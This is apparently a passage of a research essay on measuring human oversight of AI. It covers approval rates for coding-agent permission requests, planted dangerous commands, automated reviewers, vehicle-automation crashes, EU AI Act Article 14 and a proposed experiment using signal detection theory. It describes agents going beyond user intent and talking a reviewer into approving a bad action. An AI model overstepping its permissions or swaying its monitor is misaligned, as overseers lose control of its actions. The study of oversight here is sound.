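Many software developers now make approval decisions all day. They use coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a person's computer. In its more cautious settings, a coding agent asks for permission before taking a risky step, so the developer oversees single actions by approving or refusing them.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from the company that makes it. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks that many people approve out of habit. That may be true, but an approval rate cannot establish it, because

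approval rate = (1 − f) · s + f · w,

where f is the share of requests that are flawed, s is the share of sound requests that people approve, and w is the share of flawed requests that they approve. Only w measures wrongful approval. If 3% of requests are flawed, people who never make a mistake will approve 97%. If 10% are flawed, people with the same approval rate must be approving at least seven in ten of the flawed ones. If 1% are flawed, they could be catching all of them or none.

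*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in place of the user. It approves around 99% of them, more than Claude Code's users do, but it refused 90.3% of a set of artificial requests in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. A reviewer with a high approval rate can therefore still be good at detecting bad requests, if almost all the requests it receives are harmless.

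Researchers have to plant flawed requests to estimate w for people. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, so w was about 86%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

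This is much stronger evidence of wrongful approval than the 97%, but it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, which is needed to calculate their sensitivity.

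Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with human approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users normally choose how much to supervise the agent, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that no longer triggers a request. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This trust might be justified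 if the agent has worked well for months, but users might also just be tired of the requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said checking everything "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

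In the same survey, 73.0% thought they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overestimate their understanding. Still, people seem to take more care when they can see the stakes. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

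The stakes are often hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough, because it showed a command rather than what the command would do to the files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for instance, but it runs whatever code the file contains. An overseer who reads "otherwise, drive to the goal" has the same problem. (The reports all concern cases in which something went wrong, so they cannot show how often review works.)

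Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of single requests, so they seem to examine plans more closely. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, so this is some evidence against the idea that people approve anything that sounds sensible. But a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste or to add a detail, and nobody has reported how many of the accepted plans were flawed.

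None of these figures compares people who saw an agent's reasons with people who did not. The nearest comparison involves an automated reviewer. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from this reviewer because the agent might otherwise persuade it to make a bad decision with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". A version that could read those messages and the results of earlier commands did worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the decision. People may respond differently, but this result is a reason to test whether they would also catch more bad actions if they saw what an agent did without its explanations.

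### Two fatal crashes

Accident reports cover the most serious consequences. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, covers two crashes in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering and controlling its own speed at night while the driver was supposed to watch the road. In San Antonio, the car hit a stationary vehicle at 74.7 miles per hour and killed that vehicle's driver. In Philadelphia, the car hit two stationary vehicles at 72.4 miles per hour and killed their drivers. The NTSB found no record of the Ford drivers or their cars braking or steering before impact.

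In the San Antonio case, the agency concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, because of overreliance on the automation. It also blamed overreliance in the Philadelphia case, but that driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone and was driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit. San Antonio is therefore the clearer example of automation bias.

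The owner's manual stated rules for the system, including that drivers must keep their eyes on the road at all times. It also warned that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it did not specifically mention an important limit. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 miles per hour, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and make the car brake for no reason. This is the same kind of omission as the warehouse robot's missing rule about reversing.

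However, the NTSB does not list the manual, or any other explanation of how the car behaved, among the probable causes. The crashes are therefore relevant only to automation bias and are not evidence that plausible rules misled anyone. They also do not show how common the problem is, because accident reports leave out drivers who noticed a stationary car and braked.

A camera in the Ford tracked the driver's eyes and triggered a warning after five seconds of looking away. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning. A click on "approve" is similarly weak evidence that somebody has examined a request.

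### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14, which the European Commission reproduces on its website, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
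- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it has decided;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The requirement to understand a system's limits seems the most useful for approval decisions. A developer who took it seriously would tell the safety manager that the robot does not stop for people when it reverses, just as a carmaker would mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit, though separate EU rules cover cars. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. Many developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they knew they had become less careful, but they had not gone back to reading every request. Awareness might also just make overseers refuse more often, whatever they are reviewing.

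The article requires action as well as awareness for one use, identifying people remotely from a face or another physical trait. At least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A company could similarly require two people to test a robot's controller independently before either sees the developer's rules.

No record exists yet of how well Article 14 works, because the duties for high-risk systems have not begun. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems with listed purposes, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

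## How to measure whether overseers approve the right controllers

To measure whether rules help safety managers approve the right robots, an experimenter has to know which robots are flawed and count how many people approve them. Having managers rate the statement "I understand how this robot makes decisions", then comparing those who had read the rules with those who had not, would measure only reported trust. Someone who trusts a flawed robot gives the same rating as someone who trusts a sound one.

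### Why questionnaires are not enough

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trust ratings show which explanations help people most. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained some answers by listing the main ingredients it had recognised and others by showing four similar meals. The ingredient lists are closer to rules, because the reader has to apply general knowledge to a particular meal.

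In one experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Right answers when the AI was right | Right answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient list | 3.68 | 81% | 48% |
| Similar meals | 3.44 | 78% | 63% |

When people had the ingredient lists, they trusted the AI more but caught fewer of its mistakes. A company that chose between the two by asking people how much they trusted the AI would have picked the one that was worse for catching errors.

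In the other experiment, 183 people only had to predict what the AI would answer. Of these, 58% trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, whereas 65% of the people who made real decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They suspect that the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, while people making decisions could skip the harder explanations and follow the AI's advice.

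Trust ratings sometimes matched performance. When the AI gave explanations, people trusted it more and also got more answers right (74% against 68% without explanations). But nobody can tell from the ratings alone when they match performance.

Gyevnar and Towers argue more broadly against relying on questionnaires. Self-reports measure people's opinions of an explanation, and the results can change with the wording of a question or the mix of respondents. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people do. They would still ask about confidence, because people with strong false beliefs about an agent may do worse than people who never saw an explanation.

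Studies of people checking the work of AI agents have found the same gap between confidence and performance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent for six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers could read, edit and test the code before handing it over, but they fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

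Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. They rated themselves higher when they caught a defect (4.14 on average) than when they missed one (3.49). But programmers who generally gave high ratings were not necessarily more thorough than those who gave low ones. A company could therefore ask a manager which of two robots he or she checked more carefully, but should not use such ratings to compare managers.

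### Prediction and reliance scores

Researchers who want a more objective measure than a questionnaire often ask people to predict an agent's next action. Predictions are easy to score, and Gyevnar and Towers recommend this method for some purposes. They also note that the action may be easy to guess, that one action is weak evidence about an agent that takes thousands, and that the explanation can't mention the action, even if that would be the most useful thing to include.

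Next-action prediction can also miss whether someone would approve a faulty controller. If the warehouse robot's fault appears in one logged situation in a thousand, a manager who believes the three false rules will predict 99.9% of the logged actions correctly. The score would show the mistake only if the test included a situation with a person standing behind the reversing robot. Even a manager who correctly predicts that the robot will keep reversing must then decide that this is unacceptable.

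The order of the questions can also distort the score. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move without an explanation and then again with one. People in such a study might improve partly because they get a second try.

In goal prediction, people pick an agent's overall goal from a list. Towers and colleagues used this method with Ms. Pac-Man, and people often attributed a sensible goal to an agent trained to lose lives. The method can therefore show whether people recognise a bad goal. But the warehouse robot's goal, delivering parcels, is a good one, so a manager could identify it correctly and still approve a robot that runs people over.

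Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking which change to a situation would make the agent act differently. For example, the experimenter could ask the manager whether the robot would still stop if the person stood behind it instead of ahead. The answer would show whether the manager knows about the fault, but the question would also draw attention to reversing, which the manager might not otherwise have considered.

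Reliance scores measure how often people follow a system's advice. A single score mixes correct advice with incorrect advice, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two: the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of incorrect advice that they accept. Both count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. These scores separate good reliance from bad, but they apply to one recommendation at a time. A safety manager who must approve a whole robot usually has no first answer to change. The same idea works for approval decisions if the experimenter counts whole controllers instead of pieces of advice.

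### Separating good judgment from leniency

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that each controller makes an impression on the overseer, from very bad to very good. Sound controllers make a better impression on average than flawed ones, but some flawed controllers make a better impression than some sound ones. The overseer approves every controller whose impression is above some threshold.

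Two measures describe such an overseer. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions of sound and flawed controllers. The criterion, c, shows where the overseer puts the threshold. Experimenters calculate both from the share of sound controllers that people approve (H) and the share of flawed ones that they approve (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

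The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell sound controllers from flawed ones. The value of c is negative when they lean towards approving and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

In an invented experiment, overseers judge 100 sound and 100 flawed controllers without rules, and other overseers judge the same controllers with rules:

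| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sound controllers approved | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Flawed controllers approved | 40 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | −0.86 |

Without rules, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253. They differ by about 1.10, and c, which is minus half their sum, is −0.29. With rules, the values are 1.405 and 0.305, which also differ by 1.10, but c is −0.86. The rules made people more willing to approve any controller but did not change their ability to tell good from bad. Someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the rules had made people worse judges.

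Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 controllers are flawed. Without rules, overseers approve 760 sound controllers and 20 flawed ones. With rules, they approve 874 sound controllers and 31 flawed ones. The share of correct decisions rises from 79% to 89%, but the flawed share of approved controllers also rises, from 2.6% to 3.4%. A developer could truthfully report a ten-point gain in accuracy even though the rules led overseers to approve 11 more flawed controllers.

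The rules prevent 114 wrongful rejections and cause 11 wrongful approvals, so they are worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does less than about ten times the harm of a wrongful rejection. For a robot that can run people over, the harm is probably far greater than that. If the company did want more approvals, it could tell its managers to be less strict, without giving them any rules.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend signal detection theory for studying how people oversee AI. (Markus Langer is not the Langer of the photocopier experiment.) They argue that the task, the system and the person can each affect both sensitivity and response bias (measured by c). They point out that researchers who study unfair decisions must first choose a standard of fairness. Likewise, an experimenter who studies approvals must decide in advance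 what counts as a flawed controller, such as one that hits a dummy in any of a fixed set of tests.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, overseers can succeed only if they can notice the relevant cues. If the rules for a sound robot and a flawed one are identical, they contain no such cue, so an overseer who read only the rules could not tell the two robots apart (d′ = 0).

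*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a pattern much like the invented one. It asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had different kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with working alone, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither significantly changed sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those who worked alone.

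People who knew more about the task were better at telling correct from incorrect, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on the criterion. If this also holds for controllers, expert overseers would judge more accurately but would be no less prone to becoming lenient. Word puzzles are very different from robots, though, and finding no significant change in sensitivity does not prove that there was none.

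The two measures can also show real improvement. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts tried to tell AI-generated images from real ones before and after training. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their criterion changed by only 0.12, which could be chance (p = 0.23).

The same formulas can be applied to the fat-content experiment, using the rates at which people accepted the AI's right and wrong answers. With ingredient lists, people accepted 81% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.83 and a c of −0.46. With similar meals, they accepted 78% and 37%, which gives a d′ of 1.10 and a c of −0.22. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the lists made people more lenient and less discerning than the similar meals did.

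The formulas assume that people's impressions of sound controllers and of flawed ones follow bell curves of equal width. Otherwise, a change in leniency can look like a change in sensitivity. Experimenters can check this assumption by asking people how sure they are of each decision, which shows how H and F would change under stricter and looser thresholds. The formulas also fail when somebody approves all or none of the controllers of one kind, because z is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding one half to the number of approvals and one to the number of controllers of that kind. A manager who approved all four flawed controllers would then count as approving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

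### A study of approval decisions

An experiment with simulated warehouse robots could settle much of the question. Researchers would train the robots in pairs, one sound and one flawed. To produce the reversing fault, they could train one robot without ever placing a person behind it and give the other the full training.

For text classifiers, Idahl and colleagues recommend checking that the model has learned the planted fault. They also recommend using faults that could arise naturally, because people may spot an artificial one without an explanation. Here, the researchers would confirm that the flawed robot hits a dummy placed behind it and that its unflawed twin stops. They should plant several kinds of fault, so that the result does not depend on reversing alone.

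Some of the robots without flaws should behave in surprising but harmless ways, such as taking a long way around a puddle. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test that rewards people only for catching errors encourages suspicion. If every odd robot were flawed, people could do well by rejecting whatever looked unfamiliar.

Chance would decide which of four groups each participant joins. Everyone would have the same logs and the same simulator, but they would read different descriptions of the flawed robot:

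| Group | Description of the robot that ignores people when it reverses |
|---|---|
| No rules | None |
| True rules | The three familiar rules, plus "When reversing, do not stop for people" |
| Plausible rules | The three familiar rules, plus "When the battery is low, return to the charger" |
| Implausible rules | The same as the plausible rules, except that the robot stops "if something yellow is ahead" instead of "if a person is ahead" |

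The rule about the battery keeps the lists equally long. If everybody in the simulator wore a yellow vest and nothing else in it were yellow, the rule about yellow objects would match the robot's behaviour as often as the rule about people. Before the experiment, a separate panel would rate how sensible each list sounds, to confirm that the lists differ in plausibility.

The sound twin would come with the same plausible or implausible rules as the flawed robot. In the group with true rules, the twin's last rule would be "When reversing, stop if a person is behind".

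If people with plausible rules approved more flawed robots than people without rules, the rules would have caused wrongful approvals. Comparing plausible with implausible rules would show how much of that effect came from the rules sounding sensible. If both lists had the same effect, people might be responding simply to being given rules. The group with true rules would show whether rules help when they reveal the fault. Every comparison must include sound robots to show whether the groups differ in how well they distinguish flawed robots from sound ones or in how readily they approve any robot.

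Participants would have to approve or reject each robot, with no middle option, and their pay would depend on their score. If 5% of the robots are flawed, participants could gain one point for approving a sound robot, lose 19 for approving a flawed one and get nothing for rejecting either. Approving every robot would then average zero points, as would rejecting every robot, so participants would profit only by telling the robots apart. Solomon and colleagues have shown that such stakes are practical. At the end of their grid-world experiment, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, and their bonus depended on the score.

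People should also be free to test each robot in the simulator, with each test taking a little of their time. The researchers would record every test to see whether an overseer who wrongly approved a robot never tested it, tested it only from the front, or saw it hit the dummy and approved it anyway. The coding experiment suggests that this record would be informative, since programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

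The instructions should not mention planted faults. Stating a 19-point penalty would strongly hint at them, so the researchers could say that pay depends on how well the approved robots perform over a simulated year, including any injuries. Some suspicion would remain, because asking people to approve something implies that they might refuse. The researchers would have to tell participants about the faults afterwards.

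Participants should not learn the results of their decisions until the end either. In the coding experiment, programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions did. Practice may explain part of the rise. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one failure can make people more careful for a short time. The researchers should therefore analyse each person's decision about their first flawed robot separately.

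Experts should take part as well as novices. In the coding experiment, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. For robots, the relevant experts are people who approve machines for a living, who may differ from experts in logic or machine learning.

Finally, researchers should preregister the study by publishing their main comparison, analysis and reasons for excluding participants before they collect any data. In van der Waa's diabetes experiment, rules made people follow advice more often, but this result depended on excluding one participant. Readers can judge such an exclusion much more easily if they know that the researchers decided on it in advance.

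### How many people it would need

The number of participants depends mostly on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of flawed controllers that two groups approve, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments of flawed controllers. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 40% from 62%, as in the invented case, n is about 77. To tell 40% from 50%, it is about 385.

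One person's judgments are not independent, since a lenient person will tend to approve every controller. If each person judges m flawed controllers, researchers should multiply the required number of judgments, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are. With four flawed controllers per person and a ρ of 0.2, they would need 1.6 times as many judgments. Each group would then need about 123 judgments from 31 people to detect the larger effect, or 616 judgments from 154 people to detect the smaller one.

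Showing that sensitivity did not change takes a larger study than showing that wrongful approvals rose. With 77 independent judgments of sound controllers and 77 of flawed ones in each group, the 95% range for the difference in d′ would be about ±0.66. A result near zero would then not rule out that the rules had considerably improved or damaged people's judgment. Narrowing the range to ±0.3 would require about 370 judgments of each kind in each group.

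Realistic fault rates would require even more participants. If 5% of the robots are flawed, a person who judges 20 of them sees only one flawed robot. Detecting the larger effect would then take 308 people in all (77 per group), and detecting the smaller one would take 1,540. At ten minutes per robot, each person would work for more than three hours. Researchers could recruit that many novices online but would struggle to find that many safety managers. With experts, they might have to drop the groups shown implausible or true rules and compare only the other two.

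### Artificial tasks and rare faults

People who judge simulated robots for bonus points may tell us little about safety managers. The fat-content experiments give this concern some support, because people's preferences reversed when the task changed from predicting an answer to making a decision. Thinking aloud may also have been enough to change preferences. When 11 people made the same decisions while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. The best response is to make the task as close as possible to a real approval and not to ask people to explain themselves while they work.

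Even then, managers at work may not approve flawed robots at the same 62% rate. The difference between groups is more likely to carry over than the rates themselves, but that also needs testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses the same problem for the EU's AI Act. A company could fill in a checklist, for instance to confirm that its overseers have been trained and that the machine has a stop button. This costs little, but it does not show that the overseers catch errors.

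Alternatively, the company could run an experiment to see whether overseers approve the right controllers. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that experiments take time and expertise, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that companies may need to repeat the test when the system or the staff change. They suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems sensible for a warehouse robot, since most companies could not afford a large study for every update.

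An experiment in which half of the robots are flawed is cheap to run, but it may make people far more watchful than they would be at work, where faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this effect in breast cancer screening. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together in a separate session. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine work than in that session.

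Overseers may likewise miss more flawed controllers when almost every controller is sound. The researchers could estimate this effect by giving one group flawed controllers among many sound ones, and another group the same flawed controllers with an equal number of sound ones. If rule-based explanations had the same effect in both groups, later studies could use equal numbers, so that each person has fewer controllers to review.

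The screening study also shows how to answer both objections by testing real experts in their own jobs. A certification body that reviews many controllers could add planted ones to its queue, some with rules and some without, as long as it ensured that none entered service. The reviewers should agree in advance to receive occasional planted cases. Few organisations review enough robots for this. A new version of Anthropic's test with planted commands could instead vary whether people see the coding agent's reasons, and count how often they refuse safe commands.

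### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to combine these features. Several include some of them:

| Study | People judged a learned controller | Comparison with no explanation | Plausible explanations that left out the fault | Decision | People could run tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon and colleagues | Yes | Only with a group that had no choice | No | Accept an update or keep the old version | No |
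| Shefin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Pick the safer of two agents | No |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | No | No | Yes | Deploy a model or not | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2022) | No | Yes | No | Rate a model from 1 to 5 | No |
| Siu and colleagues | No | No | No | Call a specification valid or invalid | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No | No | No | Hand over code when satisfied | Yes |

The experiment by Solomon and colleagues comes closest to measuring this, but its participants were not experts, knew that an update could do harm, and saw demonstrations rather than rules. The group without demonstrations could not choose whether to accept an update, so the experiment does not show how many harmful updates people would have accepted without an explanation.

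Researchers could fill much of the gap by changing that experiment. They could let the group without demonstrations accept or refuse updates, and add groups that read plausible or implausible rules for each new policy. They could also let people run both policies on boards they choose. The original study had 62 to 76 people per group, each judging up to five updates. A study of that size could detect a rise in wrongful approvals from 40% to 62% if enough of the updates were harmful, but would probably miss a rise to 50%.
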